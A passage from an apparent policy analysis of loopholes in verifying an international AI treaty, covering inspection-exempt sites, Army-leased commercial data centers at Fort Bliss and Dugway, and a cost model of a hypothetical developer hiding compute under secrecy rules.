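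Several small excluded sites could together hold enough chips for a large training run. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread one training run over many sites with little loss of efficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a group of 5,000 chips as an example of what could take part in such a run. Twenty excluded rooms with 5,000 chips each would hold 100,000 chips. A cap on the number of exempt sites would therefore work better if the treaty also capped the number of chips in them.

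A state can also exclude a method of inspection rather than a place. Nuclear inspectors take environmental samples because traces of material can reveal undeclared work. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the United States refuses this sampling on its territory unless the President makes several findings and reports them to Congress. If a state refused to share any power readings from its data centers, every developer there would be harder to inspect, including those that had never done classified work.

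Other nuclear powers have set even wider precedents. According to Uribe and colleagues, Russia and China left the extra inspector visits out of their versions of the agreement.

### Commercial data centers on military land

The US Army has begun to lease land for commercial data centers. In March 2026 it conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle to develop about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne to develop about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The companies will pay for and run the data centers. In exchange, the Army will get a dedicated share of the computing power for AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

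More sites may follow. In November the Army invited proposals for power plants and data centers on nine other bases, with 25-year leases that it could extend (Cook 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). Companies have until January 18, 2027 to respond.

This program goes against the advice to keep AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, though there is no sign that anyone designed it to avoid inspections. A commercial cluster at Fort Bliss would stand on Defense Department land, and part of it would run weapons software. If an AI treaty used the wording of the nuclear exclusion, officials could reasonably argue that the site had direct national security significance. All the tenant's computing might then be hidden from inspectors, even though little or none of its own business came under the secrecy rules.

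Putting the Army's share in a separate hall with its own power supply and network could prevent this, because inspectors could visit the rest of the site without learning much about military work. This would be far easier to arrange before construction than after, and the Army expected at least part of the Fort Bliss site to be running by fiscal 2027, which has already begun. A treaty could also base exclusions on what the chips do instead of who owns the land.

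Negotiators could create a similar problem by accident. Scher and colleagues mention that some agreements might treat AI data centers as military facilities because of the danger they pose. A treaty that did this and also exempted military facilities from inspection would let every large developer avoid inspection without a contract or a clearance.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, officials always say yes. If Larkfield had to take on the burdens before it knew the answer, it would also weigh the chance of a refusal. In the example where it could gain $2 billion at a cost of $0.45 billion, it would give up if it thought the chance of approval was below 22.5%. Skeptical officials could therefore deter a company even when the burdens alone would not.

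Income from the secret work would offset some of the burdens. A contract that earned Larkfield $200 million after ordinary expenses would cover almost half of the $0.45 billion. The company would also have an honest reason to want the work, so its managers might never have to decide to use it to avoid inspectors. A security officer could ask for a wide exclusion out of caution, and the executives could realize later that it also helped them avoid inspection.

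States could estimate F, and parts of L, from company accounts before a treaty began. G would be much harder to estimate, because a company that planned to cheat would keep its own estimate secret and an honest company would have little reason to calculate it.

The model also leaves out punishment. When Larkfield puts its whole business under the secrecy rules to gain $30 billion, its net gain is $9.95 billion. A state that expected to catch one cheat in ten would need a penalty of about $100 billion to cancel that net gain, and Larkfield would go bankrupt long before paying it in full. If the state could catch half of all cheats, a penalty of about $20 billion would be enough.
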